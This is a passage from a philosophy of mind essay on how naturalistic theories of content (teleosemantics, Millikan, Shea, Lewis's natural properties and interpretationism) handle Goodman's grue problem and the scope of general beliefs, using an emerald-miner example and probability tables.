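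1. If selection favours a mechanism that catches flies, and the flies are the black nuisances, then it also favours a mechanism that catches black nuisances.
2. But there can be selection *for* catching flies without selection for catching black nuisances.
3. So the facts about which frogs survived do not determine what there was selection for.
4. The difference depends on what would have happened otherwise, for example whether frogs that snap at any black dot would have done well if most of the dots had been metal pellets.
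5. Only a mind that does the selecting, or laws about which traits are fitter, could settle this.
6. Natural selection has no mind, and there are no such laws.
7. So natural selection cannot distinguish properties that always occurred together.

Fodor contrasts natural selection with his granny, who breeds zinnias for the market. If the zinnias that sell well also have elaborate roots, she is still selecting for price, because price is what she has in mind. He also accuces teleosemantics of circularity. "Selection for" a trait depends on how we describe the trait, just as belief depends on how we describe its object, so he thinks a theorist who explains content by what was selected for has assumed the feature that needed explaining.

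Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replies that selection *for* a trait is a causal notion. It occurs when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, whereas selection *of* a trait only requires that the organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the cause. Selection for a trait depends on how we describe the trait because causal explanation also depends on description. This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, since causes are not mental.

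Sober illustrated the distinction in 1984 with a toy that sorts marbles. The toy has round holes, and all the round marbles happen to be red. Only red marbles fall through, but they fall through because they are round. There is selection of red marbles and selection for roundness, although nobody is choosing. Fodor accepts this verdict because the toy's mechanism determines that a green round marble would have fallen through too. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature should not determine such facts in the same way.

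He also rejects step 6. There is no law that it is better to be big than small, but a law can include conditions about the environment. In a simplified version of R. A. Fisher's 1930 model, a population mates at random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. There will then be selection for producing equal numbers of each and against producing more daughters. This generalisation does not refer to any particular species or place, and it applies to cases that have never happened.

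The toy suggests how to deal with grue. We can call a marble *rould* if it is round and is put in the toy before *t*, or if it is square and is not put in before *t*. Every marble that has fallen through so far was both round and rould. Yet a square marble first put in the toy in 2101 will be rould, and it will get stuck. Similarly, unripe fruit upset the ancestors' stomachs because of its chemistry, which did not depend on whether anyone had examined it before 2100. On this reasoning, there was selection for rejecting green fruit, not grue fruit.

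We can show that colour makes no difference to the toy by painting a round marble green and dropping it in. No similar test can separate round from rould before *t*, because any round marble we try before *t* is also rould. So Sober's distinction favours green over grue only if causal facts go beyond anything that people could have tested before *t*. He can accept this, since his claim is about what there was selection for, not how to find out. Millikan similarly says in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that the evidence for past selection can be indeterminate even when the history itself is not.

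### Properties that share the causal work

Even if the causal facts exclude grue, several other properties did contribute to the ancestors' success. The greenness of the fruit affected their eyes, and its unripeness would have upset their stomachs. According to Martínez, a theorist who starts from what sets off the detector has trouble avoiding the conclusion that it represents patterns on the retina, and one who starts from the benefit has trouble avoiding a content such as "this is good for me".

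Philosophers disagree about whether a state's content depends more on what causes it or on what explains its benefits. In an example from Paul Pietroski, imaginary animals called kimus are attracted to the red of the setting sun. They climb the hills at dusk and so escape predators called snorfs, which hunt only in the valleys. Pietroski expects us to agree that the kimus represent redness, since nothing about snorfs affects their mechanism. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replies that, if the kimus are simple enough, they represent the direction that is free of snorfs. He argues that the correlation between their state and that direction explains why climbing helped them, whether or not snorfs caused the state.

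Millikan thinks that this kind of indeterminacy is real but limited. The signal from a frog's eye does not mean that a small black speck is nearby, because being a black speck plays no part in the causal process that leads from a successful snap to the next generation of frogs. But she sees no principled way to decide whether that process involves a fly, frog food or certain proteins. A trait may also have conflicting functions. The peacock's tail is supposed to be a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and a nerve response that served two purposes might similarly have equivocal content.

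As with Papineau's point about vision, the more varied the uses of an ability, the fewer rival contents can explain all its successes. People and many animals can judge roughly how many things are in a group. Shea argues that this ability represents number rather than total surface area, because only number explains its success with many different sorts of object. Likewise, unripeness cannot explain every success of the miner's colour vision. However, more uses would not help to exclude grue, because all uses so far came before *t*.

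### The hoverfly and the quoverfly

Millikan addressed this problem when she used the hoverfly to answer Kripke's sceptic. Suppose no male hoverfly has ever spotted a female whose image was moving to the right on his retina at between 500 and 510 degrees a second. Under a different rule, which Millikan calls the *quoverfly* rule, the male stays where he is for an image in that range but turns in the usual way for any other image.

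Both rules fit every past successful chase. If a male sees an image 40 degrees to the right, moving right at 505 degrees a second, the hoverfly rule requires him to turn 169.5 degrees to the right (40 − 50.5 + 180), but the quoverfly rule requires him to do nothing. A theorist needs more than the record of past chases to say which he is supposed to do.

Millikan finds the difference in what explains that record. Earlier males caught females because they turned through the right angle. This explains their success just as well without the clause about images moving at 500 to 510 degrees a second, so the clause adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, she says, her coat keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, not because it is red and fur-lined or because it is fur-lined in the winter.

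Millikan then changes the case so that every normal hoverfly has a blind spot for images in that range and does not react to them. The quoverfly rule now fits the dispositions of all normal males as well as their history. She still holds that they are supposed to follow the hoverfly rule, because staying put did not help any of their ancestors to mate.

Because of the blind spot, Millikan treats grue differently from Dretske. For Dretske, the hidden clock in one of the glass-sorting machines could affect what that machine represents. Suppose some people had inherited a colour mechanism with a similar clock, set for 2100. The mechanism would have helped their ancestors exactly as an ordinary one would, with the clock contributing nothing. On Millikan's test, both mechanisms would have the function of responding to green, and the one with the clock would begin to malfunction in 2100.

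The argument can also cover what an animal learns. A rat that falls ill after eating something new will refuse anything that tastes the same, but not food that only looks the same. Millikan says that once a rat has been ill after eating soap, it has the biological purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, even if no rat had ever eaten soap before. It has this purpose even if the soap was harmless and an infection made it ill. So a bad sample can still produce a rule that covers new cases, as the tourist's single emerald did. What counts as "the same taste" depends on how the inherited mechanism helped earlier rats, and the theorist can again leave out any clause about 2100.

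### What the argument takes for granted

A theorist who learned "grue" and "bleen" first would have to mention *t* to define "green". He would say that the miner's ancestors did well because they rejected grue fruit. If he applied Millikan's test to our talk of green fruit, he could leave out the clause about *t*, and he would conclude that the mechanism has the function of responding to grue. The test therefore gives opposite results depending on which words a theorist starts with, unless one of the two descriptions really is simpler.

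Millikan explicitly assumes that the extra clause in the quoverfly rule is "objectively" a qualification and not a simplification. She traces this to a difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, or perhaps between laws of nature and mere regularities, but says she is not trying to defend that difference. She also does not claim to solve Goodman's riddle. Even if some properties are natural, we may still wonder how anyone could know which ones.

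This would be a weakness if she were trying to prove that green is more natural than grue, because the proof would be circular. She is instead answering Kripke's sceptic, who asked for a fact that makes one rule the right one, and she offers a fact about what explains past successes. Denying that there are such facts would be as much a problem for physiology as for teleosemantics. The sceptic would also have to deny that the heart has the function of pumping blood, since every heartbeat so far also fits the function of pumping until 2100 and then stopping.

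However, the argument depends largely on the assumption about natural properties. Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence made no use of selection, but it excluded the rivals to green in much the same way, by claiming that they do not figure in laws. Selection adds a standard that the miner can fail to meet, which can explain why she is wrong to call a blue stone green by lamplight. But she would be right to call a newly dug green stone green in 2101, and a mechanism that disagreed would be faulty, because green, not grue, explains the earlier successes.

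### Clauses that narrow and clauses that widen

Millikan's two remarks about the coat illustrate different operations. Dropping "red" from "red and fur-lined" leaves a weaker claim about the coat, whereas dropping "in the winter" from "fur-lined in the winter" leaves a stronger one, because it implies that the coat is fur-lined all year. Removing the extra clause from the quoverfly rule is like removing "in the winter", since the rule then governs the male's response to images that no ancestor ever saw.

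These operations favour different answers to the scope question. Two conditions might explain the success of our ancestors' general beliefs: that every F is G, or that every F the thinker encounters is G. The second contains an extra phrase, which we could drop as we dropped "in the winter". But the first also requires Fs that nobody encounters to be G, and this contributed no more to anyone's success than the redness of the coat contributed to its warmth. Looking for the shortest description therefore gives us a belief about every emerald, while looking for the weakest condition that explains the successes gives us a belief about the emeralds that the thinker encounters.

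Millikan's argument seems to be a better answer to the property question than to the scope question. A defender could reply that good explanations are general. Fur insulates in any season, so "in the winter" adds nothing to the explanation, even though nobody has worn this coat in July. The defender could say that, similarly, believing that all Fs are G helps when all Fs *are* G, whether or not the thinker encounters them all. But fur would still insulate in July because it keeps its structure, and nothing comparable connects the miner's success with the colour of a stone that she never encounters.

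Shea has a shorter reply to reduced content. The flies that ancestral frogs caught were all within the frogs' light cones, so a theorist could include "within my light cone" in what the frog represents. Shea answers that causal explanations do not normally mention such properties, though he does not try to say in general which ones they do. He limits this answer to simple systems. People can think about light cones and disjunctive properties by combining concepts, and a theory must allow for this because someone could come to believe that all emeralds are grue.

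### Correlations that hold for a single reason

Shea's own theory adds a requirement that bears on the valley. His theory is about states simpler than beliefs, such as those in the visual system, so applying it to the miner goes beyond what he claims. He holds that such a state represents a condition partly because of a correlation that the organism can exploit. In his definition, *a*'s being F carries exploitable information about *b*'s being G if there are regions for *a* and *b* throughout which "P(Gb|Fa) > P(Gb) for a univocal reason". Alternatively, *a*'s being F may lower the probability throughout. By "univocal" he means that the same reason applies across the whole region.

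His example is a particular shade of green, green-123, which on meat is a sign of dangerous bacteria. Someone who falls ill after eating such meat might avoid everything that colour, including certain leaves. If the same shade in those leaves happens to be a sign of a poison that the plant makes, they are right to avoid the leaves, but only by accident, because the reason that green-123 went with danger in meat has nothing to do with leaves. By contrast, someone who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings gives the age can apply this to a tree with 42 rings, even if they have never seen so many, because the same process of growth connects rings with age in every case.

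Suppose that 10 per cent of the valley's stones are green, but 98 per cent of its emeralds are. Learning that a stone from the valley is an emerald raises the probability that it is green from 0.1 to 0.98. If emeralds are green because of their composition, the correlation also holds on other continents, and the miner's experience is a good guide to the colour of the dealer's sealed stone. If the valley's emeralds are green because the local rock stains them, the correlation holds only where that rock is found.

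The definition alone does not exclude grue. Shea allows a region to be any collection of things, so the stones examined before *t* can form one. Within that region, being an emerald raises the probability of being grue and the probability of being green by exactly the same amount. Shea's remarks about disjunctive properties suggest a reply. If a nerve cell's firing makes it likely that one of three sorts of fly is present, it does so only because all three are flies, and he doubts that such an indirect connection counts as a single reason. Likewise, being an emerald makes a stone likely to be grue only because it makes the stone likely to be green, and a green stone examined before *t* is grue. This reply again treats green as the explanatory property.

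### How far a region or a kind extends

Shea based his definition on one that Millikan gave in 2000, and in 2004 she developed a related account of "natural local information". On this account, a sign can carry information within a limited domain even if it goes with something else outside that domain, provided that the correlation inside the domain persists for a reason. Millikan adds that animals are built to use only the kinds of information that were common enough in their ancestors' environments.

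One might let the region fix the scope of the miner's belief, which would then cover emeralds wherever the correlation holds for the same reason as in the valley.

| Why emeralds have their colours | Where the valley's correlation holds for the same reason | "All emeralds are green" |
|---|---|---|
| Their composition makes them all green | Everywhere | true |
| Rock in the valley stains its emeralds green, and all others are blue | The valley | false |
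| Rock in the valley stains its emeralds green, and something else makes all others green | The valley | true |

If the region fixed the scope of the miner's belief, she would believe something about all emeralds in the first case but only about the valley's emeralds in the other two. Her belief would be true in all three, so she could never generalise falsely. The same result followed when uniformity counted among Stalnaker's optimal conditions. It seems better to say that the region determines where her way of forming beliefs can be expected to work, and that her belief extends beyond it. In the third case her belief is true everywhere, but outside the valley it is true only by accident, like the belief about the leaves.

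The region also depends on how finely we distinguish reasons, which Shea's definition leaves open. If the valley's emeralds get their colour from chromium and a foreign mine's get theirs from vanadium, we could say that the two groups are green for different reasons, which would put the foreign stones outside the region. Or we could say that both are green because a trace metal in the crystal absorbs light of other colours, which would put the foreign stones inside the region.

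Millikan's account of real kinds offers a different way to extend the belief beyond the valley. A real kind is a group of things that resemble one another in many respects for a reason, so that what we learn from a few of them tends to be true of the rest. Animals of one species are alike because they share ancestors, and samples of gold because they share an inner structure. Millikan thinks that human cognition is designed to keep track of kinds and to get better at it with experience. If the miner's concept of emerald comes from a mechanism with this function, it covers every stone of the kind, including those she will never see.

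Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, uses kinds to determine the content of simple detectors such as the one in Democritus. The properties of being orange, round and nutritious kept occurring together near his ancestors because something in the world, such as the biology of peach trees, held them together. Martínez proposes that the detector represents the whole cluster, and so the presence of a peach, rather than any one of these properties. The composition of emeralds might similarly hold together their colour, hardness and crystal shape. Nothing similarly holds together being an emerald and being grue, since no process would produce blue emeralds exactly where nobody looks before 2100.

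This gives a good reason to prefer emeralds to an arbitrary collection of stones, but the miner's 200 stones belong to more than one kind. Emeralds from a single deposit often contain similar impurities, which gemmologists use to work out where a stone came from. The impurities are similar because the stones grew under the same conditions, so the valley's emeralds also resemble one another for a reason. The stones are also beryl, a broader kind that includes the blue stones jewellers call aquamarine. A theory that appeals to kinds must explain why she generalises about emeralds rather than valley emeralds or beryl. She would group a foreign emerald with her own stones, but not an aquamarine, which is evidence that her concept is of emerald. But people can sort things wrongly, as when they mistake one identical twin for the other, so a theorist cannot identify the kind simply by how she sorts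 stones.

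## Natural properties and reasonable interpretation

Causal and selectionist theories exclude grue only if green is already the explanatory property, whether in a law or in a history of selection. David Lewis made a preference for such properties an explicit part of his theory of content. As an interpretationist, he held that a person believes whatever the best overall interpretation of her would ascribe to her. An interpretation here is a complete assignment of beliefs and desires, which nobody has to produce. The theorist's task is to state the principles that make one assignment better than another.

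### Fitting evidence and behaviour

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, begins with principles of fit. A state typically caused by round things in front of someone's eyes is a good candidate for a visual experience of something round. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. A person's beliefs and desires must together make sense of what she does, given her evidence.

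Odd desires can compensate for odd beliefs, as in the case of the sealed emerald, so far too many interpretations fit what a thinker does. Lewis makes the point precise with a simplified model, in which an interpretation consists of two functions. C gives each possible world a probability before any evidence, and V scores each world for how desirable it is. As the thinker gets evidence, she discards the worlds it excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The interpretation fits if, whatever her evidence, no alternative has higher expected desirability than what she does.

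Suppose again that the miner buys the emerald that must stay sealed until 2101. The table gives a sensible interpretation of her and a perverse one. Each probability is conditional on her making the choice in question.

| World | Sensible probability | Sensible desirability | Perverse probability | Perverse desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She buys, and all emeralds are green | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |
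| She buys, and all emeralds are grue | 0.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 10 |
| She refuses, and all emeralds are green | 0.9 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| She refuses, and all emeralds are grue | 0.1 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 |

On the sensible interpretation, buying has an expected desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and refusing has 5. The perverse interpretation gives the same totals, although it attributes to her both the expectation of a blue stone and the desire for one. The first two worlds contain the same evidence and behaviour, so swapping their numbers doesn't change how well the interpretation fits.

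Lewis therefore adds principles of charity, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the thinker's life. These principles do not simply maximise true beliefs. If a swindler had dyed all 200 stones, a charitable interpreter would take the miner to believe falsely that they are naturally green. Lewis holds that a charitable interpreter will also attribute to the thinker "a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue".

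### Natural properties

Lewis uses "property" to mean any class of actual or possible things, however miscellaneous. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, and grue is as much a property as green. Only a small minority are natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties are relevant to what things can cause. Lewis leaves open whether properties are natural because of universals (entities wholly present in each thing that has them), a basic fact about classes, or basic facts about resemblance. But he denies that people's interest in properties makes them natural.

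Naturalness comes in degrees. Having a certain electric charge may be perfectly natural, but Lewis doubts that colours are. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) explains Lewis's measure of naturalness as the length of a property's shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. If green and blue each took 500 logical connectives to define, a definition of grue that used both would take over 1,000, because it would also have to define being examined before *t*. Goodman's symmetry between "green" and "grue" depended on which words a speaker learned first. Lewis measures length in a language nobody needs to have learned, so the symmetry no longer holds.

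Lewis answers Kripke's sceptic in a similar way. He writes that "quadding is worse by a disjunction", so if nothing about a person favours either interpretation, she intends to add. She could still intend to quadd if, for example, she resolved to tease philosophers by doing so. The miner can believe that emeralds are green without doing anything special. The man who dreamed that all emeralds are grue can believe it if he does enough to make the ordinary interpretation fit badly, such as betting that emeralds first dug up in 2101 will be blue.

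### The charge that the constraint is just more theory

Lewis developed this view partly in reply to Hilary Putnam. Putnam pointed out that if an interpretation of a language only has to make the speaker's total theory true, a great many absurd interpretations will do so. For example, we could take "the sealed stone" to refer to the dealer's lamp and "the lamp" to refer to the stone, and take "green" to apply to each object if and only if the other is green. "The sealed stone is green" is then true in the same circumstances as before. With similar changes to other words, the speaker's whole theory can stay true.

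A theorist might respond that "green" has to stand for a natural property. Putnam would treat this as one more sentence of the theory and find an interpretation of "natural" that makes it true. He would treat any other constraint the same way.

Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, quotes Lewis's reply that "an intended interpretation must conform to C itself", where C now stands for the constraint. The miner need not accept any sentence about natural properties, or even have heard of them. If green is more natural than its rivals, that fact limits what she can mean. Similarly, a causal theory requires that dogs cause her thoughts of dogs, but it doesn't require her to believe that they do.

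The theorist also uses words to state the constraint, so one might ask what gives those words their meaning. Stalnaker agrees with Lewis that this doesn't lead to a vicious regress. People can only state a theory of language in some language, and the constraint can apply to the theorist's words as well as the miner's. This reply would not persuade sceptics who doubt that words refer to anything, but Lewis wasn't trying to refute them on their own terms. The same reply would defend any other constraint equally well, so it gives no reason to choose naturalness.

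### Two ways for naturalness to matter

Many philosophers take Lewis to mean that natural properties are easier to refer to. On this reading, often called reference magnetism, a predicate stands for whichever property best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. On a second reading, naturalness affects content only indirectly, because it is reasonable to project natural properties and the best interpretation makes thinkers reasonable.

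Schwarz argues in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006) that Lewis never held the first view. Lewis explained the meanings of sentences by conventions, which depend on what speakers intend and expect. He developed this theory before he believed in natural properties, and he did not announce any change to it. Where he seems to endorse magnetism, he is adopting Putnam's assumptions for the sake of argument, and he warns that it would be better to start with thought than with language. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree with this account of Lewis, but Schwarz stands by it in *Lewis on magnetism*.

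Schwarz also thinks that magnetism is false. Suppose people introduce the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration alone form a much more natural class. If naturalness directly affected what words mean, "poiu" might apply only to them without anyone knowing it, even though everyone intends and expects people to use it for 7 as well.

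He grants that naturalness plays some part in Lewis's theory of thought, but suspects that Lewis could drop it without much loss. Charity already rules out many bizarre attitudes that involve no unnatural properties. For example, a basic desire for a saucer of mud is very odd, even though mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup.

In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson agrees that naturalness affects language only through thought, but he thinks Lewis's theory needs it in its account of thought. He distinguishes metaphysical naturalness, which concerns resemblance and laws, from epistemic naturalness, which concerns what people can reasonably project. Being an electron is metaphysically natural, but someone who does not know this may have no reason to generalise about electrons. Colours play little part in laws, but people can easily and reasonably generalise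 about them.

His main argument uses emeralds. Lewis treats the content of a belief as a property that the thinker ascribes to herself, so the miner ascribes to herself the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has this property, so sharing it does not make things alike. The same is true of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. Neither property is metaphysically natural to any significant degree, yet a thinker needs much less evidence to reasonably believe that she has the first. So if naturalness explains why the miner believes that emeralds are green, it must be epistemic naturalness.

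This is a strong argument for the second reading as a theory of belief, whatever Lewis intended. A metaphysical ranking of green and grue does not by itself determine how to rank the whole beliefs that involve them.

### Stalnaker's criticism of Lewis

Stalnaker raises a related problem. If the miner thinks in an inner language, we can require each of its predicates to stand for a fairly natural property. But Lewis does not assume that she does. If we have only her dispositions to act and to respond to evidence, there may be no predicates to constrain.

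Stalnaker considers requiring instead that some theory with natural predicates pick out the worlds compatible with a person's beliefs. He thinks this is probably too weak. A theorist can state the grue hypothesis using only words for green, blue, examination and time, so the requirement would not rule it out.

He also objects to global descriptivism, the view that a person's total theory fixes what all her words stand for at once. On this view, if the miner changed her mind about the size of one emerald, the contents of nearly all her beliefs would change a little. She and her cautious colleague, who disagree about foreign emeralds, could not strictly agree about the valley's emeralds either. This would make it hard to explain how people communicate or change their minds.

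Stalnaker's last objection concerns narrow content, which is supposed to depend only on what a thinker is like internally. Lewis wanted beliefs to have such content, but he also held that a state's content depends on its typical role in creatures of the thinker's kind. Two exact duplicates could then believe different things if they belonged to different kinds. Stalnaker concludes that Lewis had little reason to resist an account in which the thinker's causal relations with her surroundings help determine content.

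Schwarz finds it incredible that Lewis accepted global descriptivism about thought, since it conflicts with what Lewis wrote about belief both earlier and later. If Schwarz is right, the objection about changing contents doesn't apply to Lewis's theory, which includes causes among its principles of fit. The objection about predicates is harder to avoid if naturalness is metaphysical. But Weatherson can answer it, because evidence can support one whole proposition better than another even if neither has predicates as parts.

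### Williams on responding to reasons

Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, develops the second reading into a theory of content. On his view, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best accounts for how she is disposed to act, given her experiences. He first asks what would follow if "best" meant only that her beliefs obey the laws of probability, that she updates them properly and that she chooses suitable means to her ends.

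These structural requirements allow what Williams calls bubble interpretations, which give the miner ordinary attitudes to everything within a region of space and time around her but make her agnostic about and indifferent to everything outside it. A bubble the size of the valley would leave her with no opinion about foreign emeralds. The requirements also allow interpretations in which her starting assumptions are so strange that an ordinary morning leads her to expect the world to explode tomorrow.

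Williams therefore adds that a correct interpretation is one on which the thinker responds, as far as possible, to good reasons for belief and action. In his example, someone searches systematically and finds 500 emeralds, all green. Given suitable starting assumptions, she could become confident that all emeralds are green or that all emeralds are grue without breaking any structural rule. But if the 500 stones are a reason to believe that all emeralds are green and not that all are grue, she is more responsive to reasons when interpreted as believing that they are green, and that interpretation is correct, other things being equal.

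In Williams's theory, how strongly a property is favoured as a concept's content depends on how the thinker uses the concept. A philosopher who understands "grue" refuses to generalise with it. Her refusal would be unreasonable if her concept stood for a projectible property, so the theory favours an unprojectible one. According to magnetism, that property's unnaturalness counts against it, and her usage has to outweigh this.

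Williams uses the same strategy for moral concepts. If someone blames people for acts because she judges that the acts fall under a concept, that concept stands for wrongness, because wrongness is what makes such blame reasonable. Metaphysical naturalness matters only for concepts that people use in induction, and only if there is more reason to project more natural properties, an assumption Williams calls contentious.

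### Whether the theory assumes an answer to Goodman

Williams's theory relies on epistemology to explain why green emeralds are evidence for more green emeralds and not for grue ones. He points out that a subjective Bayesian should reject it, because on her view a person who projects grue from coherent starting probabilities is no less reasonable than one who projects green. If she is right, reasonableness cannot determine whether the miner believes that all emeralds are green or that all emeralds are grue.

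He can still legitimately borrow an answer to Goodman, because Goodman's sceptic and Kripke's ask different questions. A theorist may use a fact about what evidence supports to explain what someone believes, if that fact does not depend on what people believe. Goodman's own solution fails this test, since entrenchment depends on which properties people have projected in the past.

Weatherson points out that some properties must be better to project than others, because someone who treated green and all its rivals alike could never learn anything about unobserved emeralds. But this does not explain what makes them better. Weatherson suggests that projectible properties might belong to clusters that natural processes hold together, which would avoid Goodman's circle. He also allows that projectibility might depend on how people actually project properties. That would bring the circle back unless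 someone could describe their projections without saying what they believe.

### Why weaker contents are safer

If one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first on any evidence. An interpreter who wanted only to make the miner's beliefs as well supported as possible would therefore assign them the weakest contents available.

Suppose the world contains a million emeralds besides the 200 she has examined, and 1,000 of that million are in her valley. The table shows how probable four claims are after she has seen 200 green stones. The first column of figures uses Laplace's rule again. The second assigns an initial probability of 10 per cent to the hypothesis that all emeralds are green because of their composition, and distributes the other 90 per cent according to Laplace's rule.

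| Claim | Laplace's rule alone | With a 10 per cent chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 examined emeralds are green | 100% | 100% |
| Those and one more are green | 99.5% | 99.98% |
| All the valley's emeralds are green | 16.7% | 96.4% |
| All the world's emeralds are green | 0.02% | 95.7% |

On Laplace's rule alone, the miner should be almost certain that any particular emerald is green, but also that not all emeralds are green. The common cause would make 200 green stones certain, whereas their chance on Laplace's rule is 1 in 201, so finding them raises the probability of the common cause from 10 to 95.7 per cent. The world claim is then nearly as probable as the valley claim, but no choice of starting probabilities could make it the more probable of the two.

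Epistemic naturalness doesn't help here, because Weatherson defines it by how much evidence a claim needs compared with *equally strong* claims. The claims that all emeralds are green and that all are grue are at least rivals, since neither entails the other. But the world claim entails the valley claim, so it is stronger, and the two can't be ranked this way.

The interpreter could reply that being reasonable takes more than avoiding error, since someone who drew no conclusion from 200 green emeralds would be ignoring good evidence. Lewis's version of the theory also does not require choosing between the two claims, because C gives a probability to both. If the second column describes the miner, she is 96.4 per cent confident of the valley claim and 95.7 per cent confident of the world claim. The scope question is then whether she has this confidence about the rest of the world or, as on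 a bubble interpretation, no opinion about it. If her stones are a reason to expect green emeralds elsewhere, Williams's theory favours the interpretation on which she has this confidence.

That argument depends on how good the evidence is. On the same starting assumptions, the tourist who saw a single green emerald should give the common cause a probability of only 18 per cent, but he is sure that all emeralds are green. An interpreter who aimed only to make him reasonable would attribute a more tentative belief to him. That belief would fit his behaviour badly, because he will pay the full price of a green stone for any unseen emerald. In such cases fit with behaviour has to take priority over charity, or nobody could count as generalising rashly.

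### Applying the belief to new cases

The miner expects the dealer's sealed stone to be green because it is an emerald. If her belief were only about the valley's emeralds, it would be safer to form, but this inference from it would be unreasonable. An interpreter who wants to make sense of the inference should therefore give her belief a content that covers the dealer's stone.

Williams uses a similar argument to rule out a content that is too narrow. Suppose someone's concept of wrongness referred only to deceiving people out of self-interest. She would be unreasonable to withhold blame whenever she judged that an act fell outside the concept, because the act might be blameworthy for some other reason. Her practice is reasonable only if the concept covers every kind of wrong act.

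The miner's readiness to apply her belief to new cases therefore extends its content beyond the valley and distinguishes her from her cautious colleague. But this readiness is also compatible with a belief about only the emeralds she could single out, as were the inferences in Peacocke's account of "all". The claim about only those emeralds is also at least as probable as the claim about all emeralds.

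A theorist who accepts magnetism can prefer the wider content because emeralds are a more natural class than emeralds that the miner could single out. The second reading doesn't allow this argument, because it counts naturalness only if it affects what is reasonable, and believing the restricted claim is not unreasonable.

A defender of the second reading can look instead at the miner's confidence about the remaining emeralds. She has no reason to think that an emerald's colour depends on whether she could single it out. If she were 99 per cent confident that each emerald within her reach was green, but undecided about the others, she would be drawing an arbitrary line. This seems a good argument against a bubble interpretation. But if her thought "emeralds are green" is a separate inner sentence, the argument may not settle what she means by it, because her confidence about the unreachable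 stones could belong to some other belief. The question may not arise on Lewis's view, since he assigns content to her whole system of beliefs.

"All emeralds are green" is a poor interpretation of the miner's belief in any case, since its probability fell to zero when she saw the burnt emerald. An interpreter who wants to treat her as reasonable should instead take her to believe that most emeralds are green, or that normal ones are.

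### What a naturalist can use

Metaphysical naturalness seems available to a naturalist. A theorist can say that some properties make things resemble each other and play a role in causation without mentioning minds or meanings, and Lewis left it to fundamental physics to discover which properties are perfectly natural. Even Stalnaker thinks this commitment is hard to deny, since it rules out only the extreme view that no way of grouping things is more natural than any other. But if Weatherson is right, the theory needs epistemic naturalness, which he explains in terms of what it is rational to believe.

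Williams's theory also relies on the contents of experiences and actions, which he takes as given in his paper. In his later book, *The Metaphysics of Representation*, he explains this more basic content by biological functions. A teleosemantic theory then only has to explain the content of states such as seeing something green, and does not need a separate history of selection for general beliefs. However, his explanation of belief still appeals to reasons, which are normative, and Shea's standard for a naturalistic theory excludes normative terms.

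A naturalist might try to reduce reasonableness to reliability, so that a way of forming beliefs is reasonable if it usually leads to true ones. But whether a belief is true depends on its content, which is what he set out to explain. He can avoid this circularity by assessing abstract rules for moving from one proposition to another, without first saying who believes what. However, the rules for projecting green and grue have been equally reliable about every emerald examined so far, so they can differ in reliability only about unexamined emeralds. If those emeralds turned out to be grue, the theory would imply that the miner had believed they were grue all along.

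Schwarz suggests that general principles of charity could also be removed by replacing them with their instances. The theorist would say that people do not have a basic desire for mud, that they do not expect soup to turn into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and so on, and could add that they give more initial probability to green emeralds than to grue ones. None of these statements contains the word "reasonable", and a functionalist like Lewis can say that they are part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire".

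Someone could write a second list with grue in place of green and use it to define "grue-beliefs" and "grue-desires". The miner would have these states too, because her behaviour fits both lists equally well. She would believe that emeralds are green and grue-believe that they are grue. To explain why the first state matters and the second is only a curiosity, the theorist would have to say what makes the first list better without appealing to her behaviour.
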